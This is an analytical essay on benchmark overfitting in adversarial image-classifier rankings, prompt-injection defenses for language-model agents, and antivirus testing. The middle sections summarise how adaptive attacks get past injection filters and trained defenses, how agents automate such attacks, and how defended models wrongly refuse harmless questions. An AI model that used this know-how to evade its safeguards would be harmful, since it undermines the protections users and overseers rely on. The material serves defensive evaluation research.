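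These scores have stood up well to new attacks. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries also faced a gradient attack from outside AutoAttack, and none lost more than 0.13 points. RobustBench has a similar table for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The top entry there is a classifier from 2023, and an attack published in 2024 lowered its score from 42.67% to 42.66%.

All of these figures are still upper bounds. One CIFAR-10 entry comes with a proof that no attack allowed under this threat model can push its robust accuracy below 32.24%. AutoAttack reduced it to 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is that the classifier labels only 44.73% of unattacked pictures correctly, and it ranks 92nd.

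### Gains that vanished

The entry with the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 ranks second. It adds an extra processing step, MeanSparse, to the current leader, a classifier that a different group had already trained. The addition raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. A later test combined AutoAttack's gradient search with a method for estimating hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. The score fell to 73.10%, below that of the classifier without MeanSparse.

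The same thing happened to two other MeanSparse entries, and to a defense that adds a component called a neural ODE:

| Addition | Classifier without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 classifier | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
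| Neural ODE on a CIFAR-10 classifier | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the addition looks like an improvement under the fixed attack set, but once somebody adapts the attack, the classifier does slightly worse than it would without the addition. This is overfitting to the test, although nothing suggests that the makers meant to game it. If many researchers try small additions and publish the ones that raise the AutoAttack score, some of those additions will make classifiers more robust and others will only interfere with AutoAttack.

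Of the 98 defended classifiers ranked for CIFAR-10, only four have lost more than one point to later tests, but three of those four would be in the top five if RobustBench ranked by AutoAttack alone. An inflated score helps a defense reach the top. Researchers also have more reason to attack a leader than the defense in 60th place, which may explain part of the pattern.

### Can a fixed set of attacks be enough?

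Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they tested, and they argue that testers have to fit each attack to its defense. If so, AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of attacks, can show that a defense is weak but not that it is strong.

Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, accept much of this but reply that broken defenses tend to fail in a few recurring ways. They argue that if they exclude the kinds of defenses that most often mislead standard attacks, a common test can measure the rest reliably, and they invite adaptive attacks to correct the remaining errors. They also cite an earlier site, RobustML, which had no common test. It collected claims from the makers of defenses and relied entirely on volunteers to check them. Too few did, and the site no longer gives a full picture of the field.

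RobustBench generally excludes defenses that keep adjusting the image or the classifier during use, and this looks justified. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine such defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that all nine papers had overstated their results. One defense's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%, and another's from 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the nine weakened the underlying classifier. The defenses were also slow, and one took 518 times as long as the classifier it was meant to protect. Some of the researchers also run RobustBench and so had an interest in the result, but the drops are too large for that to matter much.

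However, these exclusions leave the maker of a new kind of defense no way into the ranking if a standard attack cannot measure it, and they give researchers another reason to keep refining adversarial training. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may bias the ranking, and say they will relax them when reliable tests exist.

The reply's point about adaptive attacks holds only if somebody carries them out. For most entries, the AutoAttack score and the best known score are identical. That could mean that adaptive attacks failed or that nobody tried any, and the table doesn't show which. The automatic warning can't replace adaptive attacks. It marks k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but it missed MeanSparse, which would otherwise rank first.

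The reply justifies RobustBench but not reliance on fixed attack sets. AutoAttack exposed most of the large false claims with little computation, as its developers promised, but people had to design attacks for particular defenses to correct the top of the ranking. Nasr and colleagues later found a much larger gap between fixed and adaptive test results for language-model defenses, whose rankings are not led by an established method comparable to adversarial training.

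Even a correct RobustBench score covers only one threat model. Classifiers that score well also tend to do better on images from other sources and on images with common flaws such as blur. But Athalye and colleagues warn that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against changes measured in another way. Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not make a classifier safe to deploy.

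### If machines can adapt the attack

Adaptive attacks are scarce because they take an expert's time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work instead. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had co-written the 2020 paper that said adaptive attacks could not be automated.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent can break image-classifier defenses. It includes 51 defenses whose public code still runs, found by searching more than 600,000 papers, and 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and may alter each image within a set limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

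In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. By July, Carlini and colleagues reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a combination of their strongest agents. The combination broke 87% of the simplified defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on these exercises (75% against 79%) but broke less than half as many real defenses (13% against 30%).

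Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The best agent in the March version failed to get 20 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, which it had to do before attacking them. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of one software library. Failures like these are weak evidence about whether adapting an attack takes special human insight, and better coding agents should overcome them.

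It is also hard to tell from the success rates what share of the defenses are weak. A classifier with a normal accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 60% can't count as broken, so even a perfect attacker would score below 100%. Finding that MeanSparse's score should be 73.10% instead of 75.28% would not count as a success either, although that correction changed which defense ranked first. Some of the defenses already had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, though giving agents the relevant paper did not help them much.

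The latest scores are from July 2025. As of March 2026, the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so today's agents would very probably do better. Related evidence comes from *Claudini*, in which Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite programs for attacking language models. Against one safeguard model, the new programs succeeded up to 40% of the time, compared with at most 10% for existing ones.

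Agents have already adapted attacks to a good number of real defenses without human help, so the 2020 paper's claim that this cannot be done no longer holds. In the March tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Even at the higher price, one attempt on each of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench would have cost less than $400.

Testing every defense with the same agent and budget, while letting the attacks vary, could remove much of the conflict between comparable tests and adaptive ones. A defense's best known score would no longer depend on whether a volunteer chose to attack it. AutoAttack would become a quick first check. Makers could still run the agent themselves and tune their defenses to it, but the agent would change its attack in response. If the agent failed to break a defense, that would still not prove the defense secure, because a better agent might succeed.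 Old entries would need retesting whenever agents improved.

### Whether real attackers use any of this

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that attackers use a public ranking as a roadmap, even though they could use the same agents for a few dollars, which would seem to strengthen that claim. For the paper, researchers from universities and companies compared the academic literature with what security teams see. According to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real-world attack.

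Part of their evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals build fake websites to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Two of these researchers also presented a study of real-world evasive phishing sites, described in Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* The study identified eleven tactics that phishers use against detectors and looked for signs that phishers generate attacks automatically.

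Network intrusion detectors seem to be similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that the practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. That paper proposes a lightweight alternative to defenses against gradient attacks, which creates an incentive to play those attacks down. But it cites the same absence of known cases that Apruzzese and colleagues reported three years earlier.

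The lack of known cases is limited evidence, because defenders may never notice a successful evasion, and when they do, they can seldom tell how the attacker found it. The evidence also comes from a time when most criminals lacked the expertise to compute a good attack, and AI agents may change that.

The worry that a leaderboard gives attackers a roadmap is weak for RobustBench, because it ranks research classifiers that sort thumbnails into categories, and nobody profits from making one of them mistake a truck for an airplane. A criminal would have to apply the lessons to a commercial product whose workings are secret and which may use a different defense.

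The ranking is also less useful to buyers if real attackers make crude changes and ignore gradients, because it measures resistance to tiny, precisely computed changes, an attack few customers face. A phisher can rebuild the whole page and doesn't need to hide the change from a detector's designers. RobustBench has helped researchers learn which ideas work, with little apparent benefit to criminals, but a company choosing a phishing filter would learn almost nothing from it.

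## Do language-model defenses tuned to known attacks withstand adaptive ones?

Researchers spent years breaking image-classifier defenses before the field had a reliable common test, and language-model defenses are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

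### Twelve defenses and a contest

Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks. The others protect against prompt injection, often in an agent, which is a language model that can act through tools such as an email account. They work in four ways:

- Prompting defenses add instructions that remind the model which text to obey.
- Training defenses show the model examples of attacks until it learns to resist them.
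- Filters are separate classifiers that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it.
- Secret-based defenses run a hidden check, such as asking the model to repeat a code word, and treat a failed check as a sign of injection.

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, a training defense, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

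For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of four known kinds of attack seemed most likely to work: following gradients, training a model to attack, searching automatically, or having people try to break the defense. They checked the successes by hand, because an attack can also make the grading program record a success that didn't happen.

They gave the attacker generous access. Depending on the defense, the attacker could see the model's inner workings, its output probabilities or only its final answers. Against the filters, the attacker also got the filter's confidence score after each try. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether anyone could break a defense, however much computation it took. Many real attackers have less access and less computing power.

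An automated attack on MELON, a secret-based defense, succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code. Publishing the design helped the attacker, but most of the attack's success didn't depend on it.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. The group result is a demanding standard for a defense, because one contestant's success counted as a success for the group.

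Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original test and the benchmarks differed. PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96% are therefore not evidence that PIGuard is better.

The figures also measure something different from a fixed test, which usually gives each attack one try at each case. An adaptive attacker keeps trying, and the case counts as a success if any try works. If a defense stops 99% of single tries, an attacker with 250 independent tries would still get through about 92% of the time, even without learning from failures. Some of the rise from 1% to 95% could therefore come from persistence. Successful attacks harm customers either way, but only failure against new attacks is a sign of overfitting.

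### Measuring the gap

Several teams measured the difference between fixed and adaptive tests in 2026. Most used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks such as banking and booking travel while some of the data it reads contains injections.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses against fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, recording the highest success rate of each type against each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these highest rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

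These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones took too many resources to run on that many, so they ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Qwen3-4B also did worse on the adaptive test when it had no defense, so that test measures something besides overfitting. Fixed attacks held out of training beat the undefended model 33.3% of the time on average, and one adaptive search beat it 57.5% of the time.

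*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on closer terms. Its automated attacker got only six rounds of revision for each target. It had no information about which defense it faced, and its only feedback was how often its injections worked. Like a fixed attack, its final injection had to work across different user requests. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attack raised the success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against another filter, ProtectAI.

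The results depended heavily on the underlying model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time even without a defense, so any defense tested against it on that model would have looked excellent.

In a few cases the fixed attack did better than the adaptive one, mostly against defenses that were already weak. Ma and colleagues explain that they required each new injection to differ from every injection the search started with, so the search could not reuse a known attack that worked. A real attacker has no such restriction and would use whichever attack was stronger. A good test therefore needs fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones.

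*PIArena* (Geng, Yin et al., 2026) compared eight defenses on the same 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing documents. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks, and the adaptive one rewrites its injections in response to the defense. Usefulness is the average score on the user's own tasks when there is no attack.

| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Usefulness |
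|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| Attention-Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |

A leaderboard based on the fixed attack would have ranked these defenses, apart from PISanitizer, in nearly the same order as one based on the adaptive attack. But the top two places would have gone to Attention-Tracker, which blocks so much that the model becomes nearly useless, and PISanitizer, which the adaptive attack beat 86% of the time. As on RobustBench, the worst errors are at the top, where a buyer is most likely to look.

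Many of the models in these tests were small, and newer ones have replaced most of the others, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The differences between the tests are more informative.

### Failing a different fixed test

A defense can also fail on new attacks that nobody adapted to it. Geng and colleagues ran the same defenses on six public benchmarks with fixed attacks. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defenses. The underlying model varies between benchmarks, so the baseline for each figure is the undefended rate in the same column.

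| Defense | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

The DataSentinel paper reported that its detector missed almost no attacks on Open-Prompt-Injection. In a later test, the detector performed perfectly on that benchmark but was practically no better than having no defense on AgentDyn. PISanitizer worked well on five benchmarks but had no effect on WASP, which consists of web pages.

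This looks like overfitting to the test, but the benchmarks also give the model different tasks. A defense built for short documents may fail against a familiar attack when it appears in an agent's long tool outputs. Either way, buyers can't assume that a good score on one benchmark will carry over to another.

### Recognizing the look of an attack

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, offer an explanation. A developer typically trains a defense on examples labeled "harmless" or "attack." In many such collections, the attacks come late in the prompt and use the same few words. A model can then reduce its training errors with a simple rule:

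refuse x whenever a surface feature φ(x) is present

Here φ(x) might be the position of a passage or the presence of a particular word. Intent should decide the label, but the surface feature is far easier to learn. A rule based on that feature scores very well on a fixed test whose attacks share it. Elsewhere, the rule refuses harmless text that has the feature and lets through attacks that lack it.

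Li and colleagues looked for wrongful refusals, using only harmless prompts. In one experiment, they put two questions from a general-knowledge test into the same prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defense called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defense, the model refused the second question 4% of the time. The defense reduced its accuracy on second questions from 62% to 5%. SecAlign, another training defense, had almost the same effect on a Mistral model, which refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. The effect was weaker in other combinations, but defended models generally refused the second question more often than the first.

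In the other main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether single words trigger rejections by giving several filters harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. A commercial filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. This difference overstates the effect of the words, because the two sets contained different prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts is a fairer test, and it showed that the effect varied widely between filters. LakeraGuard's rejections fell from 58.5% to 47.7% and ProtectAI's from 53.9% to 23.8%, while a third filter, Deepset, rejected about 87% either way.

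The adaptive studies found attacks that got past defenses. He and colleagues' search did so with injections that kept the attacker's goal but changed the features the defense inspected. Ma and colleagues found that filters did worst when the user had left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection in such a list doesn't have to look like an attempt to take over. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' attack beat PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user's request spelled everything out.

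In the extreme case, an attack contains no instruction for a defense to detect. Geng and colleagues tested documents containing false information meant to produce a wrong answer. A filter for suspicious commands cannot check whether such information is true. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a defense and with PIGuard.

### Did more training attacks make agents weaker?

If defenses learn what their training attacks look like, adding more attacks should help only if the new ones are different. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a bigger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The article is based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group that ran the seven-defense comparison.

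The researchers used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to generate successful attacks on 560 practice tasks, and PISmith found more. They then trained agents on each set of attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. In reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. In imitation, it learns to copy recorded examples of correct behavior. They tested each agent on 40 tasks with three attacks it had not trained on, and kept the worst result. The table also includes a third set of attacks, from the group's own tool, PIPETTE.

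| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Attacks found on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

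PISmith's larger collections did produce the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The third, 11 versus 19, is large but could be due to chance. Two equally strong agents, each facing 40 independent tasks, would differ by eight or more about one time in twelve.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest and produced the strongest agents, which rules out the simplest reading of the headline. He and colleagues think variety matters more than quantity. An attack tool tends to reword a trick that works, so thousands of successes may teach the agent about only a few weaknesses. PIPETTE earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. To check variety, they scored how well the techniques in each collection accounted for an unseen attack, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's collection scored about 0.60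 and RL-Hammer's about 0.20. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks.

The comparison behind the headline was only between training sets, so it does not show whether training on attacks is worse than no training. The group's earlier study comes closer to answering that question. In that study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both fixed attacks and attacks generated by RL-Hammer, which gave it some protection against new attacks overall. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the rate for an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, though the rate for one unseen attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

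PIPETTE's full method also teaches the agent to check, before each step, that the step serves the user's request. The method kept attack success rates at or below 10% on the three models that faced adaptive attacks. Before the training, the strongest attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B.

These are still the makers' own tests, and Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that such tests can prove little for image classifiers. The attacker here was a small model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. In the same tests, MetaSecAlign had a worst attack success rate of 12.5%, compared with 96% when Nasr and colleagues attacked it. The test cases and setup differed, but such a large gap shows that a claim to withstand adaptive attacks means little without a description of the attacker's strength.

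### Defenses that do not need to recognize an attack

Some defenses avoid the problem of surface features by checking what the system does. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a model three secrets and had an automated attacker try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. They tested nine configurations: no defense, six individual defenses, all six together, and all six without the output filter. The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the model's confidential instructions.

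After 25 rounds, none of the individual defenses had leaked everything. With more time, the attacker broke the five without an output filter, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. The output filter had no recorded leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter blocked replies for nearly the same reasons that the scoring program counted them as leaks. The program counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words copied exactly from the instructions. A reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks. The attacker also used the score to decide which attacks to develop, so it wasn't steered toward finding them. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a security-testing company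 that the paper recommends.

The experiment also gives some evidence for the other defenses. Deep and colleagues combined them without the output filter, and the combination did much better than any single defense in it. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and one complete secret in its original form would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained one.

Better evidence comes from *AutoDojo*, which includes defenses that limit what an agent may do:

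- Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request.
- CaMeL has one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data.
- ROPE checks where sensitive details came from, so that an account number planted in an email, for example, can't end up in a payment.

Rewording an injection does not change anything these defenses check. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptation raised the attack success rate against several defenses that had stopped the fixed attack, but not against Progent. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective defense overall. DRIFT also limits actions, but it uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptation more than doubled the success rate against it, from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra attacks may have succeeded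 because DRIFT relies partly on recognizing them.

Protection of this kind makes agents less useful. If a user asks an agent to pay an attached bill, the agent must get the amount and recipient from a document that the user didn't write. A strict rule against using such details stops a fraudulent payment but may also stop a legitimate one. CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defense on four of the five models. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of its ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points, although some of the same researchers developed ROPE and *AutoDojo*. Filters can reduce usefulness just as much, and PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half.

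It is less clear how well these limits would hold against a stronger attacker. Ma and colleagues allowed only six rounds of revision, and none of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked worked this way. The limits also depend on someone writing correct rules. They do little about false information, because an agent may repeat a planted lie in a summary without breaking any rule about its tools.

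### Overfitting or weak testing?

Most of these defenses never competed on a leaderboard. Their makers chose a benchmark and published a paper reporting a low attack success rate. The low rates could have misled readers even if nobody had tuned a defense to the benchmark, because the attacks were too weak to expose its faults.

Weak testing explains part of the gap, since adaptive attackers get more tries and do better against undefended models too. But at least some of these defenses also learned features of familiar attacks that do not carry over to new ones. Weak testing does not explain why DataSentinel blocked every attack on the benchmark its makers had used and almost none on AgentDyn, where the attacks were also fixed. It also does not explain why defended models refuse harmless questions because of where the questions appear in a prompt.

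None of these studies shows whether competition for rank makes this worse, because none compares defenses built to compete on a leaderboard with similar defenses that were not. A popular benchmark creates some of the same pressure without an official ranking, since researchers know its attacks in advance and want to beat the results in earlier papers. A leaderboard using the same fixed attacks would share this flaw and give developers another reason to exploit it.

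Later attacks have barely changed most of the scores on RobustBench, which suggests that a public ranking need not produce gaps this large. RobustBench's leading entries were trained on attacks that were continually updated, and its organizers correct the scores. Many of the language-model defenses that failed were trained on fixed sets of attacks, and their published scores stayed unchanged until another team tested them.

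## Antivirus tests: did vendors tune to the samples, and did malware writers read the results?

Antivirus tests offer better evidence about real attackers than rankings of image classifiers, which offer little because hardly anyone profits from fooling a research classifier. Laboratories have compared antivirus products in public for decades, vendors advertise the results, and criminals can make money from malicious files that the products miss.

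### A test that vendors could prepare for

For many years the standard test set was the WildList, a monthly list of viruses that volunteers had found infecting real computers. *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007) traces it to 1993, when its founders wanted to cut through marketing hype and identify the threats a scanner should detect. A virus reached the main part of the list once two independent reporters had seen it. The main certification bodies (Virus Bulletin, ICSA Labs and Checkmark) all used the list in some form. Vendors exchanged samples of the listed viruses, so each could make sure its product recognized all of them before the test.

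Vendors had plenty of time to tune their products to the samples. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) reports that each list usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered. Many testers then used a list that was three months old, to give vendors time to add detection for any viruses they had missed. A virus could therefore be five months old before a tester checked for it. Failing such a test was a bad sign, but a product could pass without having protected anyone while the virus was new.

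The list was also very short. Between October 1995 and May 2007 it gained an average of 13 viruses a month, and about 20 a month in early 2007. By then Marx and Dessmann's laboratory, AV-Test, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 225,000 files included many slight variations on the same program and the WildList accepted only malware that spreads by itself. The vendor Panda Software estimated that worms were just 8% of new malware in the first half of 2007, while Trojan horses, which don't spread by themselves, were 83%. If AV-Test's files had the same proportions, about 18,000 of them each month were worms, and the WildList gained one virus for every 900 worms.

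The reporting system was weak too. The list for May 2007 named 84 reporters, but only 11 had reported anything. Most worked for antivirus companies, which had a reason not to report viruses their own products missed, though Marx and Dessmann call this possibility "pure speculation." They also point out that the list's owner sold certifications and would earn more if products passed easily. Marx and Dessmann worked for another testing laboratory, so they had an interest in discrediting the list.

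A WildList pass could mislead buyers more or less badly, depending on which attacks they faced. Marx and Dessmann looked at Microsoft's lists of common threats from July 2007. Eight of the ten most active email threats were of a kind the WildList could include, compared with only one of the top ten threats that Microsoft's products had blocked on desktop computers. A product tuned to the list could have done well at screening email and still missed most of what reached people through websites and downloads.

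### What a pass still told buyers

In June 2007, a researcher at the antivirus company ESET reported that experts at an industry workshop had agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Replying to critics of the list the following month, Landesman conceded that it left out most kinds of malware and could miss regional outbreaks, but argued that it had "consistently improved detection across the board" by setting a clear standard. She gave no figures for this.

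Her argument about fraud is more convincing. Criminals had begun to sell fake antivirus programs, which told people that their computers were infected and then charged them for a useless cure or installed more malware. Ordinary users could not tell these programs from real ones. A certificate that every competent vendor can earn distinguishes those vendors from swindlers, though it doesn't help users choose among them.

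The test kept that limited use for years. Hawes (2016) reported in *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* that most products had no problems with the WildList or with a set of clean files they were supposed to leave alone. When nearly every product passes, buyers can use a certificate to avoid the worst products but not to find the best.

The WildList's founders wanted vendors to tune their scanners to it, so this wasn't cheating. It also made customers safer, because the viruses on the list were real. Buyers were mistaken only if they took a pass as evidence of protection against malware that wasn't on the list.

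Marx and Dessmann suggested adding a retrospective test, which would run the end-of-May versions of products against the May list once it came out in July. But they thought the results would mean little until the list covered more of the malware in circulation.

### How a score can reward the wrong thing

*AV Testing Exposed* asks who benefits when vendors tune products for tests, but it names no vendor that did so. Its four authors worked for ESET, whose products testers rank. The paper shows how a test can rank the weaker product first even if nobody cheats.

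One cause is junk in the test set, such as damaged or harmless files that the tester has mistaken for malware. Suppose one product detects 99% of real malware and flags 10% of junk, while another detects 95% and flags 80%. If 8% of the test files are junk, the scores are:

first product: 0.92 × 99% + 0.08 × 10% = 91.88%

second product: 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 80% = 93.80%

*AV Testing Exposed* reports that junk files often made up more than a tenth of a test set. A product that flagged the junk could therefore outscore one that didn't, even if it missed five times as much malware. This gave vendors a reason to flag doubtful files instead of checking them.

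Chance can also change a product's rank. In a simulation, two products truly detected 97.0% and 96.9% of a million malicious files. When the tester used a random 1,000 of those files, the results did not match the true order 44.9% of the time. With 100,000 files, the figure was still 8.2%. Many of the small differences in a published table could therefore be noise, and a vendor that redesigned its product because it had slipped a place might be responding to that noise.

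### Two vendors caught in 2015

The clearest evidence of gaming came in 2015, when three competing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, said in a joint statement that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted products that behaved very differently from those its customers used. The product had four detection engines, and every version submitted for testing had an engine licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings, which gave considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

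Qihoo eventually confirmed to the laboratories that the settings differed. It also admitted directing the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo then denied having supplied a different version and withdrew from their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

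Hiding or renewing the test samples would not have prevented this, because the Bitdefender engine may have deserved its score, even against new malware, but most customers weren't using it. A tester can guard against such a switch only by getting the product the way customers do, and must still be careful, because some of the altered versions were on parts of Qihoo's websites that appeared to be public.

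Days later the laboratories censured a second Chinese company, Tencent. In a statement quoted in *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015), they said that Tencent's products contained changes "clearly designed to improve their ratings" in AV-TEST's speed test. The changes were in all recent public versions, gave ordinary users little benefit, and could have weakened their protection.

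The laboratories didn't publish the details of what Tencent had done. AV-TEST had earlier said that an unnamed company's product skipped certain files and processes because of their names, and Cluley took this as a clue. If he was right, malware using one of those names could have escaped the scanner.

Tencent's changes are a clear case of overfitting to the test, because customers received the tuned product and gained almost nothing from the changes. But the changes improved the product's speed score, not its detection score. *AV Testing Exposed* had warned five years earlier that speed tests often measured how much a product slowed the copying of large numbers of files, a task that is easy to measure but that most people rarely do.

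A reader who signed as "drsolly" and had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier blamed the testers. He commented under Cluley's article that a test was badly designed if a vendor could gain by recognizing it, and that a tester could defeat this trick in seconds by giving the files random names. He was right about the remedy, but the vendor was still responsible for shipping a product that might protect its customers less well.

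Two cases in one year do not show how common such tuning was. Qihoo had accused Tencent and Baidu of rigging their products, and the laboratories found markers containing the names of test laboratories in both companies' software. They found similar markers in Qihoo's own software. But they found no evidence that the markers gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and they accepted both companies' explanations. In their first statement, the laboratories cleared Tencent of rigging the protection tests. They caught the company only after they also examined the speed tests, so other kinds of tuning could have gone unnoticed because nobody looked for them.

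### How much a published result tells a malware writer

Whether attackers learned anything from these tests depends on what the testers published. In 2008 Schouwenberg, who worked for the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, rated the common kinds of test by how much they would help malware writers.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Amount of malware | Risk from publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
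| Static | Scans stored files | Thousands to over a million files | Little or none |
| Retrospective | Scans new malware with an out-of-date product | Similar | Very low |
| Response time | Measures how soon vendors detect a new outbreak | Few files | Low to moderate if the results cover each file |
| Dynamic | Runs the malware on a protected computer | Dozens of files | Very high if the results cover each file |

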